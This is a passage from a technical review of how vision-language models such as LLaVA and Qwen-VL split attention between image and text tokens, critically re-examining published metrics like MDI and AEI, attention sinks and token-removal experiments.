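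One way to settle this would be to record hidden states and keys for the same tokens in one model and compare them layer by layer, using both a held-out classifier and the distance between centroids.

### Image tokens resemble text from the middle layers

All these comparisons use image and text tokens from the same layer, which may not be the fairest match. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) instead compared image tokens with text tokens from many layers. They ran about three million captions through each language model, stored the hidden states of the words at eight depths, and looked for the stored states most similar to each image token.

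The closest matches for image tokens at the input generally came from the middle of the language model, around layers 8 to 16. With Qwen2-7B and the SigLIP encoder, the closest matches always came from layer 16, whatever layer the image token came from. Krojer and colleagues first found this pattern in models where they had trained only the adapter, then confirmed it in six existing models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. They also found that image tokens change very little from layer to layer.

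This suggests that part of the early gap comes from how much processing each token has already had. A word enters the language model without any context, while an image token has already passed through a deep vision encoder. By the middle layers, the word's hidden state also reflects its context, which makes the two easier to compare. The gap could therefore shrink because the text changes, even if the image tokens barely do.

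The closest match to an image token can still be far from it, so Krojer and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge whether any of the five closest words described the patch or something related to it. On average across 15 models, this was true for 68 per cent of image tokens, compared with 32 per cent when the researchers used only the model's input vocabulary.

The share was lower in some larger models because a few text states were the closest match for most image tokens, whatever the picture showed, according to an update from November 2026. The researchers removed this effect by standardising image and text states using each group's own mean and spread, which also removes the gap between their means. In the three models with the largest drops, the share then stayed at roughly 50 to 80 per cent in all layers. Image tokens can therefore be arranged by meaning in much the same way as text, even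 when a constant offset separates the two groups.

### Does training on both modalities from the start remove the gap?

If the gap exists because the language model learned from text first, it should be smaller in a model that learns from images and text together. Serra and colleagues examined two such models, Chameleon and Emu3, both trained from scratch to produce text and images.

The gap between image and text hidden states was larger in Chameleon and Emu3 than in LLaVA-OneVision. In Chameleon, the cosine similarity between the two stayed below 0.1 in every layer. In Emu3, it began at about 0.2, as in LLaVA-OneVision, but fell to 0 in the last layers. Every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only one modality.

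A gap can therefore arise without text-only pretraining, which weakens Zheng and colleagues' explanation. These models still used images despite the gap, and most of the visual information reached the text through a single token placed just after the image.

Chameleon and Emu3 differ from LLaVA in more than their training history. Serra and colleagues suggest three causes that may act together: training the model to generate images, training it from scratch, and using an image encoder that captures local detail more than meaning. Generating images cannot be enough, because Janus and VILA-U also do so but still mix image and text in their late layers. Both started from a pretrained language model and use encoders with features closer to language, so comparing them with Chameleon and Emu3 cannot separate the effects of the other two causes.

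### An experiment that could separate architecture from data

A proper test of the fifth premise would vary architecture and training independently. Researchers could take one language-model design and one vision encoder and train three versions: on text first and images later, on both from the start, and on both with a larger share of images. They would then repeat all three with a changed architecture, for example the extra normalisation layer or separate key matrices for image and text. Each combination would need several runs with different random seeds, and every run would need the same total amount of training.

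If key separation stayed much the same across the three training schedules but changed with the architecture, this would be good support for the premise that it comes from the architecture. The opposite pattern would suggest that it comes from training. The effect of one could also depend on the other, so there may be no single cause. Measuring the same models before any training would show how much separation is present without learning.

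Suharitdamrong et al. and Li et al. have each done part of this by changing the architecture while keeping the data fixed. The missing part is to keep the architecture fixed, change the order and mixture of training, and measure the keys as well as the hidden states.

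## Whether separated keys receive less attention

Separated keys put the image at a disadvantage only if text keys receive higher scores from queries. Zheng and colleagues argue that they do, because the language model's queries formed mainly during training on text and therefore "align more naturally with textual key distributions". But neither version of their paper reports query-key scores.

### Only the offset along the query counts

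Each image key can be written as the average image key plus a remainder, and each text key as the average text key plus a remainder. The remainders average zero within each modality, so for any query q,

average image score − average text score = q·(image mean − text mean) / √d

The offset is the difference between the two means. Its dot product with the query is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so any part of the offset perpendicular to the query contributes nothing to this dot product.

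If √d is 8, the query has length 8 and the offset has length 10, then the difference in average score is 10 times the cosine of the angle between the query and the offset.

| Cosine between query and offset | Difference in score | Weight of an average image token, relative to an average text token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.2 | −2 | 0.14 |
| +0.2 | +2 | 7.4 |

The means are 10 apart in all three rows. In a prompt with 576 image tokens and 50 text tokens, and no other differences in score, the image would receive 92, 61 and 99 per cent of the attention respectively.

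Cosines of this size can easily arise by chance. If queries pointed in random directions in 64 dimensions, about a third of them would favour one modality by a factor of 3.5 or more, but they would favour the image as often as the text. A large offset can therefore make attention depend strongly on modality without putting the image at a disadvantage overall. The same offset could favour text in one query head and the image in another.

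The distance measures do not use the queries, so they cannot show which modality the model favours. For example, reversing the sign of every key leaves all distances between keys unchanged, so MMD, JS divergence and t-SNE give the same results. But it also reverses the sign of every score, so an average advantage for text becomes an equal advantage for the image.

### Why it matters that image and text share one pool

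Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, studied a similar offset in CLIP and the related model SigLIP. A single direction accounted for 94.4 to 99.9 per cent of the squared distance between the image mean and the text mean. The offset's effect depended on what the query was searching.

If a picture is compared only with captions, the offset between the means adds the same amount to every caption's score and does not change their order. If pictures and captions are in one index, the offset can push all the candidates of one modality to the top. Sharma and Saxena tested this with queries whose correct matches were always in the other modality. They scored the first ten results with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when correct matches are near the top. The score was 0.0002, because candidates of the query's own modality filled the top places. Removing the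 main direction from the vectors raised the score to 0.2160, while removing a random direction left it at 0.0002.

Removing the same direction lowered average recall in ordinary searches by 7 percentage points. The direction also encoded differences between individual pictures and captions, which the search had been using.

Attention in LLaVA and Qwen-VL resembles the shared index because one softmax divides attention among image and text keys. If the image keys had their own softmax, as in designs with separate cross-attention blocks, the offset would multiply all the image weights by the same factor, and normalisation would cancel that factor.

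Sharma and Saxena caution that their account does not extend directly to generative models. CLIP compares vectors of the same kind, so a picture used as a query lies closer to other pictures than to text. But in attention, different matrices produce queries and keys, so a text token's query need not lie closer to text keys.

### More varied scores attract more attention

Two sets of keys can have the same average score and still receive different amounts of attention. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a score above the average adds more weight than a score equally far below it removes. If two image tokens both score 0 and two text tokens score −2 and 2, the averages are equal, but the text tokens receive 79 per cent of the attention.

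For normally distributed scores with standard deviation s, the spread multiplies the average weight before normalisation by exp(s²/2). This factor is 7.4 when s is 2 and 1.13 when s is 0.5. If text scores had a standard deviation of 2 and image scores 0.5, the average text token would receive 6.5 times as much attention as the average image token, even if their mean scores were equal.

Most of this gain goes to a few tokens. When the scores have a standard deviation of 2, the highest-scoring 2.3 per cent of tokens receive half of the expected weight. In a set of 50, that is about one token, so the effect could vary a lot from prompt to prompt.

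Spread matters here because image keys resemble one another. *KVCapsule* reports an average cosine similarity between image keys of 0.99 in layer 0, 0.87 in layer 10 and 0.66 in layer 20, based on 500 examples. In layer 0, a single direction accounted for at least 90 per cent of their variance. Reaching that share took 15 of the 128 dimensions in layer 10 and 38 in layer 20.

In the example with a query of length 8, suppose every image key has length 10. If the average similarity between keys is 0.99, their remainders have a typical length of only 1, so the standard deviation of the image scores cannot exceed 1. At a similarity of 0.66, the limit is 5.8. The image could therefore receive less attention in the early layers because its keys are too similar, even if its average score matched the text's.

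This would require text keys to vary more than image keys along the query, and the evidence for that is mixed. *KVCapsule* gives no similarities for text keys. Liu and colleagues, studying compression, found that keys were less alike in the text-only Qwen2 than in Qwen2-VL given images. But the MMD values for one early layer of LLaVA suggested that its text keys were more tightly clustered than its image keys.

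A model can still attend to different parts of a picture when the image keys are similar. *KVCapsule* also compares the most attended tenth of image tokens at different steps of generating an answer. Steps 0 and 5 shared only 16 per cent of these tokens, compared with the 10 per cent expected from two random selections. The image keys do not change during generation, so the shift must have come mainly from the queries. However, the published overlaps are all close to multiples of 1/24, so they may come from a single picture with about 240 tokens.

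### The effect of position

Rotary encoding makes the score depend on the distance between the query and the key. Suppose one pair of numbers rotates by 0.01 radians per position, and a query, a text key and an image key have identical values in this pair before rotation. If the text key is 10 positions back, the pair adds almost its maximum to the score, because the cosine of 0.1 is 0.995. If the image key is 300 positions back, the pair subtracts almost as much, because the cosine of 3 is −0.99. LLaVA's heads have 64 pairs that rotate at different rates, so the total effect is normally less extreme. But the offset has to be measured after rotation, and its effect can change with distance.

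Position can also make a model appear to favour text. Agrawal, KV and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Refining Textual Embeddings*, mapped attention in Video-LLaVA, a related model that also accepts video. The input had 35 text tokens, then 256 image tokens, then the rest of the text. Attention was high on the first block of text, dropped across the image and rose again on the final text. They interpreted this as a text bias from the language model's original training.

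However, the image was always in the middle, so the effects of modality and position cannot be separated from these maps. The first tokens may attract attention because they are first, and the last ones because they are close to the query. Shin and colleagues found that early layers give more attention to later tokens within the image block, which modality cannot explain because all of those tokens are image tokens. Putting 256 text tokens in the middle, or moving the image, would help separate the two effects.

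Position is probably not the whole explanation, because Agrawal and colleagues changed the attention pattern without changing the token order. They trained a version of the model in which every text token also received the average of the image vectors. In their attention maps, this version spread its attention more evenly over image and text. However, they judged the difference by eye and did not report how much attention each modality received.

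### Tokens that absorb attention

Language models often give a large share of attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) studied sinks in text-only models in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's key was much shorter than the average key and lay apart from the others, but it still received the highest attention scores because it pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries. A separated key therefore need not receive less attention.

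On 64-token sequences, the first token received on average more than 30 per cent of the attention in 99 per cent of LLaMA3-8B's heads. With random tokens instead of ordinary text, this still happened in 91 per cent of heads, so the sink hardly depends on meaning. Gu and colleagues concluded that sinks store spare attention, since softmax weights must add up to one even when no key is a good match. When they trained models of up to a billion parameters with a function without this constraint, the sinks did not appear.

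In LLaVA, the first token is part of the text, so the attention it receives counts towards the text total. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Penalization of Language Priors* (2024) reports that text received over 90 per cent of the attention even when image tokens outnumbered text tokens. But most of this attention went to special tokens with little meaning, not to the question. The pattern was similar when the researchers removed the image or replaced it with noise. A high total for text is therefore weak evidence that queries match the keys of ordinary words.

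Image tokens can be sinks too. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that some image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B received high attention from every word, even unrelated ones. Most of these tokens were in the background of the picture. Their hidden states had extreme values in the same two dimensions as the first token's.

Kang and colleagues then stopped the text tokens from attending to these image sinks. Performance hardly changed, but it dropped substantially when they blocked the same number of randomly chosen image tokens instead. So attention to the image can also overstate how much the model uses it. However, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites later work arguing that sinks hold global information that affects the output.

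In *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold*, Jiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) averaged the attention that each image token received from all text tokens, and treated this average as the part of attention that does not depend on the query. In LLaVA-NeXT, this part was much stronger in attention from text to image than from text to text, especially in the first two layers. They suggest that training amplifies small asymmetries from rotary encoding, but did not test this.

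The average can also contain real content. If several words in a question refer to the same bus, the tokens that show the bus will have a high average. Jiao and colleagues warn that simply suppressing the most attended image tokens could remove useful information. Their pattern also concerns how attention is divided within the image, not between the image and the text.

### Replacing image tokens with text tokens

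In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test. They mainly used PaliGemma-3B, a Google vision-language model that turns a picture into 1,024 image tokens. For each of 100 pictures, they chose eight meaningful tokens from the caption and found the image token closest to each by cosine similarity at the input. They then overwrote those image tokens with the text tokens and measured how much attention the eight positions received before and after.

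Attention to the replaced positions rose in the early, middle and late layers. It also rose in PaliGemma2-10B and Qwen2-VL-2B. This gives some support to the second premise. Each text token takes the exact position of the image token it replaces, so distance from the query cannot explain the increase.

The explanation is less certain. Shanbhag and colleagues argue that text tokens enter the model with less developed meaning, so the model gives them more attention while it processes them. They rule out a change in meaning as the cause by assuming that each text token means the same as the image token it replaced, but they did not check this. Some image token will always be the closest to the word "dog", even if it shows grass. They also found that text vectors at the input are grouped mainly by spelling, so closeness at this stage is a poor guide to meaning.

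Other explanations are possible. A word among image patches is unusual and could attract attention for that reason. The paper describes inputs in which the caption follows the picture. If the replacement experiment used these inputs, each inserted token repeated one from the caption, and the repetition could have attracted attention. Inserting random words would help test both explanations. The researchers also did not match the lengths of the vectors, and a vector's length can affect how quickly its token changes from layer to layer.

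The inserted tokens seem to have received less attention than ordinary text. In PaliGemma-3B, they mostly received between 0.0005 and 0.0015 in the early layers and between 0.002 and 0.004 in the late ones. In a separate plot for the same model, the average text token received between 0.0047 and 0.0061. If the two plots are comparable, being text explains only part of the difference in attention between image and text tokens, and position or attention sinks could explain some of the rest.

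### What the attention averages show

Shanbhag and colleagues also report average attention from text queries to each kind of key. The last column is the average attention per image token multiplied by the number of image tokens.

| Model | Average per image token | Average per text token | Total for the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.0004 | 0.079 | 37% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 0.0003 | 0.092 | 26% |
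| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.0032 | 0.0012 | 81% |

The first row corrects what seems to be a labelling error. The paper gives 0.042 as the average attention weight from text queries to image keys in PaliGemma-3B, but over 1,024 image tokens that would sum to 43, and a query's attention weights cannot sum to more than one. Swapping this value with the one for image queries to text keys makes the weights for both kinds of query sum to one if there are eight text tokens.

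In the two PaliGemma models, an average text token received far more attention than an average image token, but with only eight text tokens, a single sink among them could raise the text average considerably. In Qwen2-VL, the average image token received more. The text average probably includes zeros for later words that a query cannot attend to, but leaving these out would only about double it, to 0.0023. The image also seems to come first in this input, so any sink at the first position would raise the image average. These averages are therefore not a reliable measure of how well queries match the two kinds of key.

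In Qwen2-VL, image queries gave exactly zero attention to text keys. A simple explanation is that the image came first, so the causal mask kept its tokens from attending to the text. The average attention between image tokens was 0.003906, or 1/256, which is exactly what 256 image tokens at the start of the sequence would give. PaliGemma lets image tokens attend to the prompt, so its image-to-text values are above zero. Shanbhag and colleagues instead treat the zero in Qwen2-VL as a sign of textual bias and limited exchange between the modalities.

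### The missing measurement

In their later version, Zheng and colleagues measured attention. After fine-tuning that brought image and text keys closer together, text tokens attended more to the image in most layers than in the original model. They did not compare this with attention after ordinary fine-tuning. Their listed settings for LoRA, the fine-tuning method they built on, also include the query matrix. If they trained the queries too, the increase might not come from the keys alone. Li and colleagues, who passed keys between models, also measured attention weights without separating the scores used to compute them.

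A direct test would record the queries of question and answer tokens and the keys of all earlier tokens, both after rotation, and compute their scores in each head. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 query heads across its layers and Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784. If the scores are roughly normal, the result for each query splits into three parts:

log(image total / text total) = log(N_image / N_text) + (m_image − m_text) + ½(s_image² − s_text²)

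where N is the number of tokens, m the average score and s the standard deviation. With 576 image tokens and 50 text tokens, equal averages and standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, the image would receive 64 per cent of the attention. If its average score were also 2 points lower, its share would fall to 19 per cent. The second premise concerns only the middle term, while the attention total depends on all three.

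Researchers would need to report attention sinks separately, because one extreme score can distort the average and the spread. They could remove the effect of position by recomputing the scores with every key rotated as if it were the same distance from the query. They could also replace the image with an equally long passage of code or a foreign language to see how much scores differ between two kinds of text.

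The second premise would have good support if most heads gave image keys lower scores than text keys at equal distance, and if this gap were larger than the gap between different kinds of text. If some heads gave higher scores to image keys and others to text keys, the separation might instead help different heads specialise. Such a mixture is plausible, since Kang and colleagues found heads in LLaVA-1.5 whose attention concentrates on the relevant parts of the image.

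## Modality bias measured as a share of attention

The third premise in Zheng and colleagues' argument is that text receives more attention than the image. This can be true per token without being true in total. In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured attention both ways in nine models. Huyu Wu and Xinhan Zheng co-authored both papers.

### Attention share, MDI and AEI

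Suppose the text tokens of a prompt receive a share P of the attention and make up a share Q of the tokens. Wu and colleagues combine these two numbers in two indices. The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) is the average attention per text token divided by the average attention per non-text token. The Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) is text's share of attention divided by its share of tokens. In terms of P and Q,

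MDI = [P / (1 − P)] ÷ [Q / (1 − Q)]

AEI = P / Q

MDI and AEI both equal 1 when text and non-text tokens receive the same attention on average. If text makes up 10 per cent of the tokens and receives half of the attention, the MDI is 9 and the AEI is 5. For a single prompt with known token counts, either index determines the other, although Wu and colleagues call them "related but not redundant". They differ mainly in range, since AEI cannot exceed 1/Q (10 in this example) and MDI has no upper limit.

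The researchers recorded each generated token's attention to the prompt, averaged it over all heads in two layers, and rescaled it to add up to 1. This leaves out attention between generated tokens, so P is a share of the attention to the prompt, not of all attention.

### The last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B

On MMMU-Pro, Wu and colleagues report an average of 118.6 text tokens and 3,584 image tokens per prompt for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so text makes up 3.2 per cent of the tokens. In the last two layers, text received 45.6 per cent of the attention and the image 54.4 per cent. The AEI, which divides text's share of attention by its share of tokens, is 0.456 / 0.032, or about 14. The MDI compares attention per token. An average text token received 0.0038 of the attention and an average image token 0.00015, so the MDI is about 25, even though the image received more attention in total.

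The published MDI is 33.1 because the researchers computed attention per token for each prompt and then averaged over prompts, which gives short prompts more influence. Suppose text receives half of the attention in two prompts, one with 50 text tokens and one with 150. Attention per text token is 0.01 in the first prompt and 0.0033 in the second, for a mean of 0.0067. Dividing the average text attention (0.5) by the average number of text tokens (100) gives 0.005.

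GraphGPT-7B, a model that reads network data, shows the opposite combination. Its prompts had 597 text tokens and 24.5 graph tokens. Text received 86 per cent of the attention in the last layers, but the MDI was 0.20, which counts as dominance by the graph.

The figure of 3,584 image tokens is doubtful. Wu and colleagues resized each picture to at most 1,280 × 28 × 28 pixels, and an image token in this model covers 28 × 28 pixels, so a picture should produce no more than about 1,280 tokens. The paper gives 3,584 as the exact average for both pictures and videos, and this is also the width of the model's hidden states, so the researchers may have read the wrong dimension of an array. Two other results add to the doubt. Qwen2.5-VL-72B has an AEI of 60.43 in its middle layers, which would require more than 7,000 image tokens alongside the same text. For two biology questions that the paper discusses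 individually, the MDI and the attention shares imply about 2.7 image tokens per text token, compared with 30 in the averages.

If the attention shares are right and only the token count is wrong, prompts with 1,280 image tokens would have a late MDI of about 12 and an early MDI of 0.8. The early value means that an image token would receive slightly more attention than a text token. Some questions include several pictures, which would raise both values.

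### MDI by depth

The table gives MDI for the first two, middle two and last two layers, as Wu and colleagues published it.

| Model | Input | Early MDI | Middle MDI | Late MDI | Late AEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | image | 2.26 | 21.12 | 33.10 | 14.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | image | 3.84 | 54.96 | 26.03 | 13.95 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | image | 9.33 | 92.21 | 24.46 | 14.60 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | image | 1.91 | 8.07 | 15.63 | 3.36 |
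| Kimi-VL-A3B | image | 2.27 | 3.78 | 28.39 | 2.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | video | 10.72 | 74.13 | 86.95 | 47.84 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | video | 19.14 | 140.10 | 157.53 | 76.26 |

Every value is above 1, so by this measure the average text token received more attention than the average image or video token in every case. The researchers also conclude that text dominance "typically intensifies in deeper layers". This is true of LLaVA and the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL, but in the two larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL the MDI peaks in the middle layers and then falls by half or more.

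Kimi-VL's late MDI of 28.39 probably has a misplaced decimal point. The paper's appendix gives average attention of 0.0070 per text token and 0.0025 per image token, a ratio of 2.8. Kimi-VL's AEI falls steadily with depth, from 3.91 to 2.59.

Total shares give a different picture:

| Text's share of attention | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 17.5% | 59.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.9% | 34.8% | 45.6% |
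| Kimi-VL-A3B | 71.5% | 54.7% | 47.4% |

If the third premise is about total attention, it is true of LLaVA from the middle layers onwards and of Kimi-VL except in the last layers, but false of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at all three depths. The LLaVA figures are approximate because the late-layer share in the appendix implies an AEI of 4.2, while the main table gives 3.36.

### Why the number of tokens affects MDI

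Wu and colleagues suspected that the number of tokens drives text dominance. To test this, they repeated the non-text tokens 5 or 10 times without changing the text. The late MDI rose in all three models:

| Model | Original | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B (speech) | 1.16 | 6.73 | 8.70 |
| ChatTS-14B (time series) | 3.52 | 9.28 | 16.25 |
| GraphGPT-7B (graphs) | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.35 |

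The proposed cause is "attention dilution," in which each non-text token receives less attention as the number of non-text tokens grows. But in a single head this cannot raise the MDI. Softmax divides every exponentiated score by the same sum, so extra copies of non-text tokens shrink the weights of individual text and non-text tokens in the same proportion, leaving the ratio of text to non-text weights unchanged.

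The number of tokens starts to matter when researchers average over heads. Suppose a prompt has 10 text tokens and 100 image tokens. In one head, each image token has an exponentiated score of 1 and each text token has a score of 0.1, so the image receives 99 per cent of the attention. In another head, each image token scores 0.001 and each text token scores 1, so the text receives 99 per cent. On average over the two heads, the image and the text each receive half of the attention, and the MDI is 10.

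Removing 90 of the image tokens while keeping all the scores the same lowers the image's share only to 91 per cent in the first head and leaves it close to zero in the second, so its average is 45 per cent. But only 10 image tokens now share that attention, so the MDI drops from 10 to 1.2. Each head's own MDI stays the same, at 0.1 in the first and 1,000 in the second.

Ten copies would leave the MDI unchanged if every head behaved alike and the scores stayed fixed, and would raise it tenfold if the total shares stayed fixed. The measured increases were between these two cases, at 4.6 to 7.5 times, although copying also changes the tokens' positions and their hidden states in later layers.

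Total attention shares moved in the opposite direction to the MDI. In GraphGPT, the MDI switched from graph dominance to text dominance with ten copies, but the AEI and the token counts imply that text's share of attention fell from 86 to about 81 per cent.

### Removing image tokens from LLaVA

In the reverse experiment, Wu and colleagues removed image tokens from LLaVA-1.5 on MMMU-Pro. They compared random removal with two methods that try to keep the informative tokens. FastV keeps those that receive the most attention inside the language model, and FasterVLM those that receive the most from a summary token in the vision encoder. These are the results with 90 per cent of the image tokens removed:

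| Method | Late MDI, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | Late MDI, 13B | Accuracy, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 15.63 | 33.23% | 17.68 | 34.62% |
| Random | 3.49 | 30.29% | 3.78 | 31.52% |
| FastV | 3.51 | 33.35% | 3.72 | 33.90% |
| FasterVLM | 3.46 | 33.70% | 3.68 | 34.28% |

Randomly removing image tokens cut the 7B model's MDI by more than three quarters without changing its parameters, which means that much of the original MDI reflected the number of image tokens. The image's total share of attention also fell, from 28 per cent to about 13 per cent, as calculated from the AEI and the token counts. Text therefore became less dominant per token even though its total share of attention rose.

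The three methods also have almost identical MDI values, but in the 7B model the accuracy of random removal and FasterVLM differs by 3.4 points. Accuracy evidently depends more on which image tokens remain than on how much attention each one receives. FasterVLM's half-point lead over the untouched model is too small to interpret without error bars, which the paper does not report.

Further tests gave similar results. On 500 questions from MMBench-EN, accuracy was 73.4 per cent with the full image. With three quarters of the image tokens removed, it was 73.6 per cent with informed selection and 70.6 with random removal. On MVBench, a video benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 61 per cent with all video tokens, 64 with an informed half and 58 with a random half. Its MDI was 524 with the full video, about six times its value on the other video benchmark, 272 with the informed half and 314 with the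 random half. The model's MDI can vary from 33 to 524 with the input, so it does not have a single level of text dominance.

### Higher resolution and the DSMD metric

Xu Zheng's group, which had earlier replaced pictures with blank ones, objects to attention per token for the same reason. *Diagnosing the Curse*, by He, Liao and colleagues, describes a "scaling paradox": a higher-resolution picture produces more image tokens, which raises measures of text dominance even if the model's preference has not changed. They tested Qwen2.5-VL on pictures from 112 by 112 to 896 by 896 pixels. At 28 by 28 pixels per token, these pictures produce 16 to 1,024 image tokens, so the MDI would rise 64-fold if text and image kept the same total shares of attention.

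He and colleagues propose an alternative called Depth-wise Stratified Modality Dominance (DSMD). It groups prompts with similar token counts and analyses attention within each group. Because an average over a few layers can hide where the bias occurs, DSMD then combines the layers, giving more weight to those associated with correct answers. They report that DSMD does not show the spurious rise with resolution and reflects how the benefit of sharper images levels off.

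Comparing prompts of similar length is a sensible correction, but it does not establish what a balanced model should score. An MDI of 1 is not a natural target at any resolution, because there is no obvious reason for a patch of blank sky to receive as much attention as the word "not". Weighting layers by accuracy brings the metric closer to what the model uses, but a layer can be associated with correct answers without causing them.

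### The questions with the highest MDI

Wu and colleagues tested whether the model pays less attention to the image when the image matters less. They sorted MMMU-Pro questions into five equal groups by their MDI in LLaVA-1.5-7B, then compared accuracy with and without the image. Adding the image lowered accuracy from 20 to 15 per cent in the group with the lowest MDI and raised it from 10 to 30 per cent in the group with the highest.

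They conclude that the model allocates attention badly, because it favours text most on the questions where the image is most important. But the same result is evidence against using attention to measure how much the model uses the image. If low attention per image token meant that the model neglected the image, removing the image from these questions should have barely changed accuracy. Accuracy fell by two thirds, so the model was relying most on the image in the same questions for which the MDI suggested the least use of it.

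The length of the question could also explain the pattern. LLaVA-1.5 always has 576 image tokens, so if text receives 60 per cent of the attention, the MDI is 17 with 50 text tokens and 6 with 150. Short questions would tend to have a high MDI, and more of the information needed to answer them may be in the image. Comparing questions of equal length would test this.

The groups may also be small, since the accuracies the paper discusses are all multiples of 5 per cent, which is consistent with as few as 20 questions per group. At that size, a 20-point gap would be a difference of four questions. The two biology questions are even weaker evidence, because two chosen examples cannot establish a trend. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered the one with an MDI of 2.3 correctly and the one with an MDI of 7.1 incorrectly.

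### Other evidence on attention and use

*Look on Demand* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026; not the *LLaVA-Mini* group) compared the scores of text and image tokens before softmax in Qwen3-VL-8B, on 232 school science questions. The average text score was higher in every layer, by a factor of about 2.5. This gives some support to the second premise, that queries match text keys better, but the averages pool all heads and do not separate out the effects of position or attention sinks.

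However, the factor of 2.5 has no fixed meaning. Scores of 5 and 2 have a ratio of 2.5, and adding 5 to both reduces it to about 1.4 without changing the attention weights. Softmax depends on the difference between scores, and the researchers do not report that difference. They acknowledge a related problem in LLaVA-1.6-7B, where some scores are negative and their sum has no clear interpretation.

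Qwen3-VL-8B depended heavily on the image despite the higher text scores. Removing the image lowered accuracy from 92.7 to 68.1 per cent when the prompt included a written hint, and from 81.9 to 57.3 per cent when it did not.

A layer can give the image a lot of attention without contributing much to the answer. Che and colleagues found that layers 14 and 22 of LLaVA-1.5-7B mattered most for counting objects, but the heads that attended most to the image were in the first layer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, the important heads were mostly in the middle layers and also attended most to the image.

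Where attention falls within the image can matter more than how much the image receives in total. Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, gave models four solved examples of a puzzle about finding the odd shape or colour, followed by a new one to solve. They then spread the models' attention evenly over the image tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 69.1 to 45.4 per cent, about the same as with no examples. If the intervention left the image's total share of attention unchanged, as its description suggests, neither the MDI nor the AEI would have changed in the layers where they intervened.

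### Why studies of depth disagree

Several studies, including *When Language Overrules*, have examined how attention to the image changes with depth, and their results conflict. According to *Buried in Textual Debt* (2026), it is well documented that the image's share is high in the first few layers and then drops sharply, so that deep layers attend almost entirely to text. The 54 per cent in the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B does not fit this pattern.

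Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, found that attention to the image peaks in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL models. They used only the head in each layer that attends most to the image, while Wu and colleagues averaged over all heads. If one head in a layer attended strongly to the image and the other 31 did not attend to it, the layer would score high by the first method and low by the second.

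The image's share of attention also depends on the length of the answer. Sammani and Deligiannis found that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declines, as the model attends more to what it has already written. Their attention shares include the generated text, which the MDI leaves out.

Even within one model, the task can determine whether attention to image tokens drops in deep layers. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) examined a model that both interprets and generates pictures. Attention to image tokens fell sharply in deep layers during interpretation but stayed high in all layers during generation.

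Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme result in *From Table to Cell*. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B pictures of tables and measured attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. Image positions received exactly zero attention in the last four layers on all 180 prompts, and in all 36 layers on the 30 prompts they examined more closely. In that smaller set, the question received 4.9 per cent of the attention in the last four layers, the word "Answer:" 6.6 per cent, and the system prompt, formatting and other text 88.5 per cent.

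The researchers suggest that the visual information has already passed into the text tokens by the time the model answers. That could explain low attention to the image but not exact zeros. Softmax gives every token a positive weight unless a mask excludes it or the weight is too small for the computer to store. In 16-bit numbers, a weight below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ can round to zero. To produce the zeros this way, every image token in every head would have to fall below that limit, even in the first layer. The researchers added up the weights in a more precise format, but that cannot restore weights already rounded to zero.

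An error in the attention mask or in the matching of positions seems more likely. Kwok and colleagues confirmed that the picture reached the vision encoder and that the prompt had the right number of image tokens, but neither check tests the mask. They could have measured attention from the question tokens to the image. If that was zero in every layer too, the model could not have used the picture.

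Other studies found that models in the same family attend to the image. *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (2026) plots this attention by layer for Qwen3-VL 2B and 4B, and additional training raised it mainly in the middle and late layers. Sammani and Deligiannis found weak but visible attention to the image in the last layers.

Weak attention to image tokens in the late layers may also have little effect on the answer. When Sammani and Deligiannis removed all image tokens from the last 5 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, its accuracy on WeMath, a test of problems with diagrams, rose from 72.3 to 73.1 per cent. Accuracy was 70.5 per cent when they removed the tokens from the last 10 layers and 52.1 per cent when they removed them from the last 15. On LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning about pictures, removing them from the last 5 layers lowered accuracy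 by 3.4 points, so image tokens in the late layers can still affect the answer.

| Study | Model | Attention measured | Pattern with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | From generated tokens, average of heads | Image share falls from 95% to 54% |
| Sammani and Deligiannis | Qwen3-VL | From generated tokens, strongest head | Peaks in the middle |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6-7B | For the first generated token, sum over tokens | Image leads only in early layers |
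| Wang and Li | Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma-3 | From the last prompt token to relevant parts of the example pictures | Near zero in the middle, rises late |
| Kwok and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | From the last prompt token, average of heads | Exactly zero throughout |

Most of these results could be true together, because they describe different tokens, heads and tasks. Only the exact zeros are hard to reconcile with the rest.

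### Comparison with the distances between keys

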